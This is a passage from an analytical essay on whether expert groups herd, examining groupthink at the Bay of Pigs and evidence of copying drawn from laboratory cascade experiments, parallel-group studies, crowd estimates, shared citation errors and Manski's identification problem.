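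Documents from before the landing support part of this account. In a February *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant (Schlesinger) to President Kennedy*, Schlesinger predicted a wave of protest and sabotage around the world. In a second memorandum, on 5 April, he wrote of the landing, "I am against it". He also apologised for not giving "a properly ordered answer" when Kennedy asked his opinion after a meeting the day before, which fits his later memory of having held back. Janis calls his objections strong, but Schlesinger was more hesitant in the second memorandum, where he judged that the risks of going ahead "slightly outweigh" the risks of calling it off. By 10 April he was advising Kennedy on how to limit the political damage.

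Others had doubts too, and some put them in writing. The State Department's *Editorial Note* records that Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, questioned in January whether such a small force could achieve anything worthwhile. According to a chronology reproduced by the A-Mark Foundation, officials meeting on 7 February could not agree on what to recommend. In *Memorandum From the Under Secretary of State (Bowles)* (1961), Chester Bowles told Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, that he found the proposal "profoundly disturbing".

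The military chiefs assessed an earlier version of the plan, with a different landing site, in a February *Memorandum From the Joint Chiefs of Staff to Secretary of Defense McNamara*. They gave it "a fair chance of ultimate success", but warned that the Cuban army could eventually destroy the beachhead without a popular uprising or reinforcements, and that the air strikes could fail if the CIA had underestimated Cuba's air defences. The chiefs had therefore questioned some of the CIA's assumptions about Castro's forces on paper, and they proposed sending their assessment to the CIA's director. Janis, however, writes that none of Kennedy's advisers even questioned the CIA planners about those assumptions.

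The evidence about the meeting of 4 April is harder to use. General Gray, a military participant in the planning, wrote in his notes that Senator William Fulbright spoke against the plan and that Rusk also opposed it, while McNamara and two others approved. But according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume X*, all the president's other advisers supported the plan against Fulbright. Gray wrote his notes on 9 May, three weeks after the defeat, when people had good reason to remember their doubts. He also recorded Rusk saying on 6 April that the plan was as good as anyone could devise. Janis casts Rusk as a mindguard because he did not pass on the objections of Bowles and two other officials. If Gray's notes are right, Rusk had at least voiced his own objections.

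Kennedy asked a committee under General Maxwell Taylor to investigate the failure. It found that the president and his senior officials had been greatly influenced by the belief that the invaders could become guerrillas if they lost the beachhead. Yet according to the State Department's summary, Richard Bissell, who ran the operation for the CIA, told Kennedy at a meeting on 29 March that the force would have to be withdrawn if it failed. Perhaps Kennedy and his advisers missed the significance of this, or perhaps they later overstated how much they had relied on the guerrilla option. Gleijeses (1995), who studied declassified documents and interviewed participants, concluded that the CIA and the White House had misunderstood each other throughout. If so, some people who seemed to agree had different operations in mind.

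Other explanations do not require conformity. Janis himself puts much of the blame on faulty intelligence, which all the advisers received from the same agency. *Twenty-Five Years of Groupthink Theory and Research* (Turner and Pratkanis, 1998) describes another explanation, by Roderick Kramer (1998), who argued that political motives could produce what Janis had attributed to group dynamics. Using declassified records, oral histories and memoirs that had appeared since Janis wrote, Kramer concluded that Kennedy, and later Lyndon Johnson over Vietnam, had judged their options mainly by the political losses they might suffer. Schlesinger's memorandum of 5 April, written before the landing, gives this some support because it lists the disadvantages of calling the operation off, including the appearance of a "failure of nerve". But a president can have political reasons for a decision while his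 advisers conform to his wishes, so Kramer's evidence weakens Janis's explanation without excluding it.

### Choosing cases because they failed

Janis chose to study fiascos, and Aldag and Fuller argue that this made it impossible to learn even what causes them. Suppose leaders state their preference early in 80% of all cabinet decisions, and this makes no difference to the results. Someone who studies only the failures will still find an early preference in about 80% of them, and it will look like a cause.

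The same difficulty arises with a well-known study of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart after launch in 1986. Esser and Lindoerfer (1989) coded statements in the official report and found that twice as many fitted groupthink as contradicted it. The proportion that fitted rose during the last day before the launch. But Aldag and Fuller point out that any group that has to decide will tend to converge as the deadline approaches. The study also included no successful launch for comparison, as Esser and Lindoerfer acknowledged.

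Whether a group fails can also depend on luck. *Groupthink, Bay of Pigs, and Watergate Reconsidered* (1998) argues that President Nixon's advisers came close to getting away with the Watergate cover-up, which Janis considered his best example of groupthink. If they had succeeded, nobody would have studied them as a failed group, even though their deliberations would have been the same.

Clark McCauley (1989) went back to Janis's descriptions and counted how many of the supposed causes, or "antecedents", were present in each case. These included isolation from outside opinion, a leader who promotes a preferred option and members with similar backgrounds. McCauley also asked whether people had complied, meaning that they agreed in public without being persuaded. He split the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 into two decisions, a quick agreement that the response should be military and a more careful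 choice of a naval blockade. *Alive and Well after 25 Years* (Esser, 1998) gives the results for each decision.

| Decision | McCauley's classification | Antecedents present (of 8) | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watergate cover-up | Groupthink | 8 | No |
| Escalation in Vietnam | Groupthink | 6 | Yes |
| Missile crisis: military response | Groupthink | 6 | No |
| Bay of Pigs | Groupthink | 5 | Yes |
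| Advance into North Korea | Groupthink | 5 | No |
| Pearl Harbor | Groupthink | 3 | No |
| Missile crisis: blockade | Not groupthink | 5 | No |
| Marshall Plan | Not groupthink | 4 | No |

The Bay of Pigs decision met no more of the antecedent conditions for groupthink than the blockade did, and Pearl Harbor met fewer than either successful decision. All eight groups were cohesive and under external threat, so these two conditions cannot explain why some decisions went wrong. The groupthink decisions met an average of 58% of the other six conditions, and the comparison decisions met 42%. Without Watergate, the groupthink average falls to 50%.

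McCauley found compliance in two of the six groupthink decisions and in neither of the comparison decisions. This is very little evidence of a difference, because two instances scattered at random among the eight decisions would both land in the groupthink set 54% of the time. In the other four groupthink decisions, members seem to have believed what they said, but McCauley's categories do not show whether they adopted the view because colleagues held it or because they found the same arguments convincing. The recount also depends on Janis's descriptions, so it would miss anything he left out.

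### Janis's defence and the larger studies

Janis anticipated part of this criticism by comparing the fiascos with two successes, the Marshall Plan for rebuilding Europe and the missile crisis. The missile crisis is the more informative comparison because Kennedy's advisers in 1962 were largely the same people who had approved the Bay of Pigs, so differences in ability could not explain the better result. Janis credits changes in how Kennedy ran the discussions, and those could explain it. But the problems were also different, the advisers had just been through a humiliating failure, and Janis knew how both decisions had ended when he described them.

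Philip Tetlock (1979) analysed leaders' public statements instead of relying on Janis's descriptions. In the groupthink cases, leaders spoke about the issues in simpler terms and more favourably about their own side, as the theory predicts. The theory also predicts more hostility towards opponents, which he did not find. In 1992 Tetlock and colleagues used historians' accounts of ten decisions and agreed with Janis on all seven of his original cases. They did not classify the failed attempt to rescue American hostages from Iran in 1980 as groupthink, so their method did not label every failure groupthink. An earlier, more casual analysis had found all eight symptoms of groupthink in that decision.

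The larger studies are better still, because they compare many decisions with different results. Herek, Janis and Huth (1987), in *Decision Making during International Crises*, examined 19 crises that American presidents had faced. They checked for seven defects in how each decision was made, such as ignoring alternatives or searching poorly for information, and scored the outcomes separately. Decisions with more defects had worse outcomes. Welch (1989), in *Crisis Decision Making Reconsidered*, used new evidence on the missile crisis, the best documented of the cases, to argue that the study's sources were incomplete.

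Schafer and Crichlow (2002), in *The process-outcome connection in foreign policy decision making*, studied 31 later decisions and had 21 foreign policy experts rate the outcomes. The group's structure and its handling of information were both related to the outcome, while the situation it faced mattered little. Two studies with different cases therefore suggest that careless decision making tends to end badly. They are weaker evidence about herding, because researchers coded the process from accounts that historians wrote after the event, and because a group can neglect alternatives without anyone copying anyone else, just as a president deciding alone can.

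Most of this research gives little support to Janis's view that cohesion is essential to groupthink. Tetlock and colleagues found no support for it as a cause in their ten cases. *Antecedents of groupthink* (1996), which extended the study of 19 crises, identified five main causes, and cohesion was not among them. Won-Woo Park (2000) tested 23 of the theory's predictions in the laboratory. Aldag (2022), in *Groupthink*, reports that two were supported and that seven effects were significant in the opposite direction. However, Park's participants were playing roles, and Janis intended the theory for groups under severe stress. The experiments therefore give more reason to doubt that groupthink is general than to conclude that it didn't happen in Kennedy's cabinet room.

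### Dietary fat as an information cascade

A second case is a whole profession's advice to the public. From the 1960s on, American health authorities increasingly recommended eating less fat to prevent heart disease. John Tierney, a *New York Times* columnist, called this a cascade in *Diet and Fat* (2007), drawing on *Good Calories, Bad Calories* (2007) by the science journalist Gary Taubes.

In Tierney's account, the physiologist Ancel Keys was the confident first mover. The American Heart Association considered the evidence against fat inconclusive in 1957, but supported a version of Keys's view in 1961, when Keys sat on its committee. A Senate committee recommended a lower-fat diet in 1977, relying heavily on one Harvard nutritionist, Mark Hegsted, who then helped write the government's 1980 dietary guidelines. That year a board of the National Academy of Sciences found too little evidence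 to tell all healthy Americans to cut down on fat, and critics attacked its members for their links with the food industry. Tierney argued that by this stage fear of such attacks was also sustaining the consensus.

The reports of 1957, 1961, 1977 and 1980 show institutions adopting similar positions one after another, and prominent scientists disagreeing in public. The statistician Jacob Yerushalmy and the physician Herman Hilleboe, New York State's health commissioner, had criticised Keys's comparison of countries as early as 1957. Tierney and Taubes later inferred that each institution followed the last one instead of assessing the evidence for itself. But institutions that read the same studies could have published the same sequence of reports. Researchers also published their data and arguments, whereas people in the standard cascade model see only one another's choices.

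Daniel Steinberg, a cholesterol researcher, told nearly the opposite story in *The Cholesterol Wars* (2007). He wrote that many doctors resisted the link between cholesterol and heart disease for decades and accepted it only when trials supported it. The turning point was a 1984 trial in 3,806 men with high cholesterol, in which a cholesterol-lowering drug reduced heart attacks and coronary deaths by 19%. That sequence looks more like a response to shared evidence than herding. However, the trial tested a drug, so it could not show that the recommended diet would work.

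In *Ancel Keys and the Seven Countries Study* (2017), Katherine Pett and colleagues, including the nutrition researcher Walter Willett, defended Keys against the charge of choosing countries to fit his theory. The historian Ann La Berge was more sympathetic to the critics. In *How the Ideology of Low Fat Conquered America* (2008), she described how doctors, government, the food industry and the health media promoted low-fat eating without clear evidence that it prevented heart disease. Her account and Steinberg's are compatible if evidence about cholesterol persuaded researchers, while officials and journalists extended the advice beyond what that evidence supported.

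It also matters which claim is supposed to have failed. In a trial of nearly 49,000 women, published in 2006, a diet lower in total fat did not significantly reduce coronary heart disease. The evidence for cutting saturated fat is more favourable. Lee Hooper and colleagues (2020), in *Reduction in Saturated Fat Intake for Cardiovascular Disease*, combined the results of long-term trials and found about 17% fewer cardiovascular events among people who ate less of it, though little effect on deaths. A critic who treats all the advice as one mistaken consensus will look for herding behind some conclusions that were reasonably sound. For the other conclusions, tracing who cited whom would be a better test of herding than the order in which the official reports appeared.

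### The bacterial cause of stomach ulcers

In the popular version of the ulcer story, a dogmatic medical profession clung together against a correct idea and for years ignored the two Australian doctors who proposed it, Robin Warren and Barry Marshall. They reported in 1983 that they had found curved bacteria in inflamed stomachs, and they came to argue that the bacteria caused ulcers. Most doctors blamed excess acid and stress. In 1984 Marshall drank a culture of the bacteria and developed inflammation of the stomach. He and Warren won the Nobel Prize in 2005.

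Kimball Atwood disputed this in *Bacteria, Ulcers, and Ostracism?* (2004). Researchers in several countries began investigating the bacteria soon after the first reports, and Atwood argued that doctors were right to wait for trials before changing treatment. The dates support him. Marshall and colleagues published a controlled trial in 1988, and others followed. In a 1993 trial with 104 patients, ulcers came back in 8% of those who took antibiotics and 86% of those who took a placebo. A US National Institutes of Health panel recommended antibiotics for infected ulcer patients in February 1994. Leading opinion changed about eleven years after the first report and about a year after the 1993 trial.

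In *Ulcers and Bacteria I*, the philosopher Paul Thagard (1998) explained why doctors were at first sceptical that bacteria cause ulcers. They had good reason to think that the stomach was too acidic for bacteria, and drugs that reduced acid did heal ulcers. The bacterial explanation fitted poorly with what they knew in 1983 and much better after the trials. Marshall's experiment on himself could not settle the matter, because he did not develop an ulcer. On Thagard's account, doctors could have judged the evidence for themselves both when they rejected the idea and when they later accepted it.

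Marshall and Warren did meet resistance. An Australian society of gastroenterologists rejected their paper for a meeting in 1983 while accepting 56 of the 67 submissions. Researchers' publications also provide little evidence about ordinary doctors, who were slower to change what they prescribed. But either reasonable doubt or deference to colleagues could explain both the rejection and the slow change in prescribing.

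The longer delay came before Marshall and Warren. Some earlier researchers had seen bacteria in the stomach, but in 1954 Eddy Palmer examined biopsies from more than a thousand patients and found none, probably because he used an unsuitable stain. Most researchers then lost interest for almost thirty years. Kevin Zollman discusses the episode in *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010). In his models, scientists who all learn of each other's results quickly can abandon a correct hypothesis after a few misleading findings, even though each responds sensibly to the evidence. Palmer's study resembles the shared report in the 70% example because it gave everyone who read it the same misleading evidence.

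### Following cases forward

A better design selects cases by features that people could see at the time, then checks how they turned out. Robin Greenwood, Andrei Shleifer and Yang You (2019) did this for stock prices in *Bubbles for Fama*. They looked for every case since the 1920s in which an American industry's share prices had more than doubled within two years, both in absolute terms and relative to the market, and found 40. In 21 of them, prices fell by at least 40% at some point during the next two years.

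A crash followed only about half of the 40 steep rises, and average returns after the rises were not unusually low. A historian who started from famous crashes might conclude that steep rises end in crashes, because most of those crashes came after one. Crashes were still more likely than usual after a steep rise, and some details, such as volatile prices and companies issuing many new shares, helped to predict which industries would crash. The 40 episodes are less informative than they appear, since several happened together in the late 1990s.

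This does not show how many of the rises were due to herding, because investors may all have responded to the same good news. A researcher could still apply the design to expert opinion by listing every near-unanimous report from a certain kind of panel over twenty years, noting which panels had collected members' views separately before discussion, and counting how many conclusions were later reversed in each group. She would have to define a reversal before looking at the results, since opinions have no market price that can visibly collapse.

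Medicine has something close to this. For *A Decade of Reversal* (2013), Vinay Prasad and colleagues went through ten years of articles in a leading medical journal and found 363 that tested an established practice. Of these, 146 contradicted the practice and 138 supported it. Because the count includes practices that survived, it is a much better guide to how often accepted medicine fails than a collection of scandals. It probably overstates the rate for medicine as a whole, because doctors are more likely to test practices that someone already doubts.

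### Which scientific consensuses last

In *Identifying Future-Proof Science* (2022), the philosopher Peter Vickers proposed criteria that an observer could apply before the outcome is known. He considered a claim very likely to last if at least 95% of the relevant scientists would state it as an established fact, without hedging, and if they belong to a large, international and diverse community. He argued that no claim meeting these conditions has ever been overturned. The old belief that continents do not move did not meet them, since geologists outside North America were more open to continental drift than those within it.

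Few scientific communities were large and diverse enough for the test before the mid-twentieth century, so the record is short. If a hundred independent claims had met the criteria and none had failed, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3%. Applying the test to the past also requires judgement, because nobody polled most of these communities. The belief that acid rather than infection caused ulcers might have come close to 95% support in 1980. Vickers could answer that few doctors would have called the absence of a bacterial cause an established fact, but that is hard to check now.

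Meeting the criteria also reveals little about how a community reached its agreement. A diverse membership makes a common bias less likely, as Tucker argued, but 95% of a diverse community could still rely on one faulty study. The threshold is also so high that it excludes most of the disputed forecasts for which people want to know whether experts are herding.

Naomi Oreskes, a historian of science, questioned in *Why Trust Science?* (2019) whether many notorious failures had involved a consensus. One example is the theory that higher education would damage women's reproductive health, which Edward Clarke, a Boston doctor, promoted in 1873 on the basis of seven cases. Mary Putnam Jacobi, also a doctor, soon published evidence against it from a much larger group of women. Oreskes also found geneticists and social scientists who opposed eugenics, and stressed the regional disagreement over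 continental drift.

This usefully corrects stories in which everybody believed the same thing. But almost any scientific claim has had critics, including claims that turned out to be right, and a historian who knows the outcome also knows which critics to look for. Oreskes chose her cases because the science had gone wrong, so they cannot show whether failed claims met more open dissent than successful ones. Testing that would require deciding in advance how much dissent rules out a consensus, then counting the critics of both kinds of claim.

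Open dissent doesn't rule out herding among the majority. Fulbright spoke against the Bay of Pigs plan in front of the president and most of his advisers, but some of those who stayed silent or approved may still have been following Kennedy. To find out, we would need to know what each of them privately thought before the meeting, and Schlesinger is one of the few who wrote it down.

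## Evidence that people copied one another

Experimenters can work out what someone would have concluded alone, because they hand out the evidence themselves. Outside experiments, investigators usually have to look for traces of copying, such as a mistake that several people repeat.

### Laboratory cascades

Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt (1997) produced information cascades with two urns. One urn held two balls marked *a* and one marked *b*, and the other held the reverse, so a private draw pointed to the right urn two times out of three. Students guessed in turn which urn the experimenters were using. Everyone heard the earlier guesses but not the earlier draws. After two guesses of A, a third student who draws a *b* ball does best to guess A anyway. Anderson and Holt knew the draws, so they could tell when a student had gone against her own. *When Herding and Contrarianism Foster Market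 Efficiency* (Park and Sgroi, 2008) reports that herding occurred less often than theory predicted, at a rate of 73%.

This method only detects copying when a follower's draw conflicts with the earlier guesses. A student who draws an *a* ball and guesses A may be following her draw or the others. Çelen and Kariv (2004), in *Distinguishing Informational Cascades from Herd Behavior in the Laboratory*, avoided this problem by asking about beliefs. Each of eight participants received a private number between −10 and 10 and had to guess whether the eight numbers added up to more or less than zero. Before seeing her own number, each participant set a cutoff above which she would guess "more". A cutoff of −10 meant that no number could change her mind, so she was in a cascade. With a cutoff of −6, she would guess "more" 80% of the time, but a number below −6 would still lead her to guess "less".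 If everyone in a group sets a cutoff like that, their guesses may well be unanimous, but the others can still learn a little from each one.

An interviewer could ask a similar question of experts whose forecasts nobody can check yet, such as what evidence would change their minds, and how much. The answers could be misread, because someone with strong evidence of her own may be as hard to persuade as someone who is simply following the others.

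Experimenters can also measure whether people follow others too much or too little. Someone who wants to be right as often as possible should abandon her own signal once it is more likely to be wrong than right. Weizsäcker (2010), in *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, pooled 13 cascade experiments and found that the average player did not abandon her signal until the odds against it exceeded 2 to 1. When following others was best, players usually didn't. In an earlier version of the paper, Weizsäcker reported that players in those situations earned 53% of what was possible, only slightly better than choosing at random.

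Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012), in a comment also called *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, pointed out that Weizsäcker had estimated how reliable the signals were from the draws that happened to occur, although the experimenters had fixed the true reliability in advance. In four treatments, the estimate implied that the first player could do better by contradicting her own signal, which is impossible. With the true values, and 30,683 decisions by 2,948 people, the reluctance to follow remained but was smaller. Players switched to following others at odds of about 1.6 to 1. They made the better choice 60% of the time when it meant following others and 92% of the time when it meant trusting their own signal. Many of their mistakes cost them little, so they still earned 87% of the possible amount when following others was the better choice.

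In both analyses, people in these experiments copied less than they should have. Traders in market experiments also herded less than theory predicted. Park and Sgroi count a trader as herding if she would have sold at the start but buys after prices have risen. Only 31% of the predicted herding occurred in their experiment, and trading against the crowd was more common than herding. Their participants were students, but Cipriani and Guarino (2007) found a similar figure, 23%, among finance professionals.

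These participants had nothing to gain from agreeing with anyone. In *Information Cascades*, Hung and Plott (2001) also tested rules that rewarded conformity, as some professional settings do, and observed substantial cascades. Çelen, Kariv and Schotter let participants see either their predecessor's action or her advice. The two should have been equally informative, yet people followed advice more readily than they copied actions. Experts who write recommendations for one another may therefore be more prone to copying than the urn experiments suggest.

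### Parallel groups

Random assignment can reveal copying even when nobody knows the private signals. If an experimenter randomly splits people into several groups that cannot see one another, the groups start with much the same evidence, habits and opinions. When the groups reach very different conclusions, the most likely reason is that members copied whatever the first few people in their own group happened to do.

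In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), Salganik, Dodds and Watts let 14,341 people listen to 48 unknown songs on a website and download the ones they liked. Some saw no download counts. The others were divided among eight separate "worlds" and could see how often people in their own world had downloaded each song. Stronger social influence made the hits bigger and harder to predict. One song ranked 26th among listeners who saw no counts, but first in one world and 40th in another. Quality still mattered, since the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well.

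*Leading the Herd Astray* (Salganik and Watts, 2008) describes a follow-up experiment with 12,207 participants. Partway through, the researchers inverted the popularity ranking, so some later listeners saw false counts. For most songs, the false popularity became real. But the very best songs recovered over time, so the market as a whole did not settle into the inverted order.

Michael Macy and colleagues (2019) applied the design to politics in *Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization*. In two experiments, 4,581 Democrats and Republicans gave their opinions on issues chosen to be unfamiliar. In some worlds they could see which party had so far been more favourable to each position. The parties divided more sharply in those worlds, but which party took which side could change from one world to another. An observer who saw only one world could probably have explained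 the division convincingly by the parties' values. Opinions based on years of work should be harder to change than opinions on unfamiliar issues, though.

The design would also separate some of the explanations in the 70% example. Suppose eight groups of a hundred people judge the project separately. If everyone has read the same report, all eight groups will agree. If each group forms its own cascade, there is a 74% chance that at least one group will disagree with the others. Any split would rule out the shared report, and agreement among all eight would favour the report over cascades by nearly four to one. The test doesn't require anyone to know whether the project succeeds. Agreement would not rule out selection, because eight groups recruited from the project's supporters would agree too.

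Nobody can rerun a profession's history, but websites sometimes allow a partial substitute. In an experiment on 101,281 comments on a news site, Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor (2013) gave a small, randomly chosen share of the comments an initial positive vote. The vote raised their final ratings by 25% on average. Because the comments were chosen at random, their quality could not explain the difference. An initial negative vote had no such lasting effect because other users corrected it.

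### Seeing other people's estimates

Numerical estimates, unlike yes-or-no guesses or downloads, show how far people's opinions moved, especially if each person gives one estimate before and one after seeing what others think. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, tested 144 students at a Swiss university in twelve groups of twelve. The students answered each of six questions five times. One question was how many murders Switzerland had recorded in 2006. After each round, they saw the group's average for two of the questions, every answer for another two, and nothing about the others' answers for the remaining two. They sat in separate cubicles and earned money only for accuracy.

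Seeing one another's answers greatly reduced the spread of students' answers but hardly changed the error of the group's combined estimate. The error fell slightly when students saw only the average, perhaps by accident. Most guesses were too low, but a few enormous ones inflated the averages, which then pulled the low guesses in the right direction. For the population density of Switzerland, the average first guess was 2,644 people per square kilometre, and the true figure was 184. After students saw others' answers, the truth also lay nearer the edge of the range of answers, and students were more confident.

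Simon Farrell objected, in a letter whose title gives the argument: *Social influence benefits the wisdom of individuals in the crowd* (2011). An identity that Lorenz and colleagues used themselves supports this. With errors measured as squared distances,

error of the group average = average error of the individuals − spread of their estimates.

If the spread shrinks and the group's error stays the same, the individuals' guesses must have become more accurate on average. Suppose three people guess 10, 20 and 30, and the truth is 24. Their average misses by 4, a squared error of 16, and their individual squared errors average about 83. After talking, they guess 18, 20 and 22. The group's squared error is still 16, but the average individual squared error has fallen to about 19. The truth now lies outside the range of their guesses, so an outsider who used that range to judge the uncertainty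 would be misled.

In their reply, Rauhut, Lorenz and colleagues (2011) argued that better individual estimates can come with overconfidence, and wrote of "collective tunnel vision". The disagreement is partly about whose accuracy matters. A student who moves towards a sensible average has some reason to feel surer of her answer. But the students' confidence may tempt an adviser who hears twelve similar answers to count them as independent, which she has no reason to do.

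Later work supports both sides, depending on the circumstances. In one estimation game in *Modelling Influence and Opinion Evolution in Online Collective Behaviour*, the typical participant's error fell from 11.9 to 9.8 points on a 100-point scale over three rounds, with most of the improvement in the first exchange. *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012) reproduced earlier experimental results with a simple mathematical model and concluded that whether influence helps or harms a group depends on how accurate and how varied its initial estimates are.

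Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, found the same kind of dependence when they reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people. Giving some people more influence than others can reduce the error when a few wild guesses dominate the average, because the more influential people are unlikely to have made those guesses. Unequal influence tends to increase the error if the first guesses are close to a bell curve.

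None of this affects whether the Lorenz experiment detected copying. The spread of guesses fell compared with that of students who saw nothing, which shows that people moved towards one another. An organiser could measure this drop without knowing any of the answers. But the drop does not show that people moved too far, since other people's guesses are evidence too.

Even first estimates may not be entirely independent. The students' first guesses were less spread out when they knew that others would see them, mainly on the questions about crime. Lorenz and colleagues suggest that people may have avoided extreme answers for fear of standing out. An organiser who wants independent first estimates should therefore consider keeping them private permanently and telling people so in advance.

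### Shared errors

Outside experiments, people seldom leave a record of their views before and after hearing from others. But shared mistakes can also be evidence of copying, and scholars have long used them to work out which scribes copied from which old manuscripts. Two scribes who both write the correct word could have got it from anywhere, but if both leave out the same line or write the same nonsense word, one probably copied the other, or both copied a manuscript that already had the error.

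Suppose that authors who look up a reference get the page number wrong 1% of the time, and that there are fifty equally likely ways to get it wrong. Two authors who each look it up will both be right about 98% of the time. If the second instead copies the first exactly, both will be right 99% of the time, so two correct page numbers are almost no evidence of copying. Two authors who each look it up will make the same mistake only 0.01 × 0.01 / 50 of the time, or once in 500,000 cases. If the second copies the first, both will have the same mistake once in 100 cases, so a shared mistake multiplies the odds of copying by 5,000.

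Publishers have planted errors to catch copiers. In *Feist v. Rural*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1991, 1,309 listings in Feist's telephone directory were identical to Rural's. The number of matches was weak evidence of copying, because two accurate directories of the same area will share many listings. But four of the matching listings were for people Rural had invented.

In *Read before you cite!* (2003), Simkin and Roychowdhury looked for repeated misprints in scientific references. A physics paper by Kosterlitz and Thouless had about 4,300 citations, and 196 of them misprinted the volume, page or year. There were 45 distinct misprints, and the most common, a wrong page number, appeared 78 times. So 151 of the 196 citations repeated a mistake that someone had already made.

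Simkin and Roychowdhury extrapolated from the 196 misprinted citations to all 4,300 by assuming that authors copy a misprinted reference as readily as a correct one. If the 45 people who introduced a misprint had all consulted the original and the other 151 had not, then 45/196, or 23%, of citing authors had consulted it. But people can also introduce a new misprint while copying, and after modelling this, Simkin and Roychowdhury put the share at about 20%.

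Critics suggested other explanations, and Simkin and Roychowdhury (2011), in *Theory of citing*, tested several of them:

- **Chance.** Some slips are easier to make than others. But even if one particular misprint had a 1 in 50 chance of occurring, it should have turned up about 4 times among the 196, and the most popular one turned up 78 times.
- **Authors repeating themselves.** A scientist may reuse her own faulty reference in several papers. Allowing for this raised the upper estimate for the Kosterlitz and Thouless paper from 23% to 29%.
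- **Errors in the database.** Simkin and Roychowdhury compared 88 of the misprints with the articles themselves and found that 16 of the references were correct in print. The database had introduced the mistake.

They also extended the count to twelve papers. The estimated share of authors who consulted the original ranged from 11% to 58%, with a pooled estimate of 18%. Misprints are rare, so some of the individual estimates are based on small samples, and one paper had only 20 misprints.

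A copied reference is weaker evidence that the citing author did not read the paper. Someone may read an article and then take the reference from a colleague's list to save typing. Simkin and Roychowdhury concede that they cannot rigorously prove otherwise, and appeal to simplicity. A copied page number is even weaker evidence that the citing author copied an opinion.

Errors of content are more informative. Two sociologists, Cole and Cole, misquoted a passage by the philosopher Ortega in three places, altering its meaning. Simkin and Roychowdhury describe a study by Hoerman and Nowicke, which found that of seven later papers that cited Cole and Cole and quoted the passage, six reproduced all three errors. Their authors had taken at least part of what they believed about Ortega from other people.

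A repeated error may also come from a faulty source that everyone used. The database was such a source on a small scale, because authors who relied on its faulty entries would have made the same mistake without looking at one another's papers. Manuscript scholars can partly distinguish copying from a shared source by comparing errors. If one copy contains all the errors of another and adds some of its own, the first probably descends from the second. If two copies share some errors but each also has errors the other lacks, both probably descend from a third. An investigator could compare two experts' reports in the same way if they contained enough mistakes.

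A shared method can also produce the same error repeatedly. From the 1920s until 1956, biologists believed that human cells have 48 chromosomes, when they actually have 46. Chromosomes clumped together in the preparations, so several people could honestly have miscounted them. But when Joe Hin Tjio and Albert Levan published the correct number in 1956, they mentioned that colleagues working on liver cells had repeatedly counted 46, and had suspended their study because they could not find all 48. Those colleagues had good evidence of their own and distrusted it because of what everyone else reported. Their account of what they had seen established this, which the wrong counts alone could not have done.

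Misprints probably reveal less copying now that authors import references from databases. *Detecting Invisible Triangular Citations in Biomedical Research Using a Dual-Threshold Framework* instead uses similar wording and overlapping reference lists to look for authors who learned of a paper through an intermediary and then cited only the original. Both clues are more ambiguous than a misprint, because two people who work on the same question will often read the same papers and use the same phrases.

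### How a claim spreads through citations

*How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (Greenberg, 2009) traces a belief about inclusion body myositis, a muscle-wasting disease, through the medical literature. Many specialists believed that beta amyloid, the protein that accumulates in the brain in Alzheimer's disease, was abnormally present in patients' muscle fibres and damaged them. Greenberg, a neurologist, collected all 242 English-language papers in the PubMed database that discussed the claim and recorded the 675 citations they made in discussing it. A colleague checked 17% of the papers, including all those with original data.

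Ten of the papers contained the original data. Four of them, all from one laboratory, supported the claim, and two of those four probably reported largely the same results without citing each other. The other six weakened or contradicted the claim. Three of these six, from independent laboratories, covered 35 patients, of whom 28 had no affected fibres and the other seven had five or fewer in samples that typically contain thousands. Yet the four supportive papers received 94% of the 214 citations to the ten papers.

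Reviews did much to spread the claim. Greenberg counted chains of citation, in which one paper cites another that cites a third, and found 220,553 that supported the claim. One review was part of 63% of them, and four reviews from the same research group accounted for 95%. Any active literature will produce a large number of chains. If ten papers each cite all the earlier ones, their 45 citations form 1,013 chains. The share that runs through a few reviews is more informative than the total, because it shows how many authors could have been misled by the same summary.

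Greenberg also found that claims changed meaning as papers cited one another. Some papers suggested that the protein might build up before other damage, and later papers cited them for this as a fact. Of 37 citations supporting this idea, nine led to papers that contained nothing about the order of events. Three papers cited a study as confirming the main claim, although the study had found no beta amyloid in three of its five patients.

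The unequal citation counts alone do not establish copying. A scientist who is convinced of a view may overlook contrary results on her own. Dorothy Bishop says in her lecture *The psychology of experimental psychologists* that for a year or two, her talks on the genetics of language disorders cited three twin studies that agreed and omitted one that did not, although she knew it well and had worked with its authors. The laboratory that produced the four supportive papers on beta amyloid also wrote two of the critical ones, and it never cited one of those two in its later work on the subject, which looks more like attachment to a theory than copying.

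The nine citations to papers that did not address the point are better evidence of copying. An author who had read the cited paper carefully would have noticed the problem, so she probably took the claim from somewhere else. Carelessness or a mix-up between papers could explain one or two cases. A stronger test would be whether several authors attached the same irrelevant citation to the same sentence.

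Greenberg described the result as an information cascade, but the term fits only loosely because the contrary data were already in print. The method works whether or not beta amyloid causes the disease, because anyone can check a citation against the paper it cites. For a forecast that nobody can check yet, a misquoted survey figure or an estimate credited to the wrong person could provide similar evidence.

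### Influence, similarity and common surroundings

Most of the time, investigators have no shared mistake to trace and know only that people in the same circle hold similar views. Charles Manski (1993), in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*, showed why this is usually not enough to tell whether people copied one another. He compared the problem to watching a person and their mirror image move together. An observer who knew nothing about optics could not tell whether the image causes the person's movements or reflects them.

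The difficulty can be put in terms of expert estimates. Suppose that an expert's estimate *y* depends on her own evidence *z*, with weight 1, and that two other things may affect it: her colleagues' average estimate *ȳ*, with weight *b*, and their average evidence *z̄*, with weight *c*. A positive *b* means that she follows her colleagues' conclusions. A positive *c* means that she learns from the evidence they show her. Leaving out constants and random error,

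*y* = *z* + *bȳ* + *cz̄*.

Averaging over the group gives *ȳ* = *z̄*(1 + *c*)/(1 − *b*). Putting this back into the first equation gives

*y* = *z* + *z̄*(*b* + *c*)/(1 − *b*).

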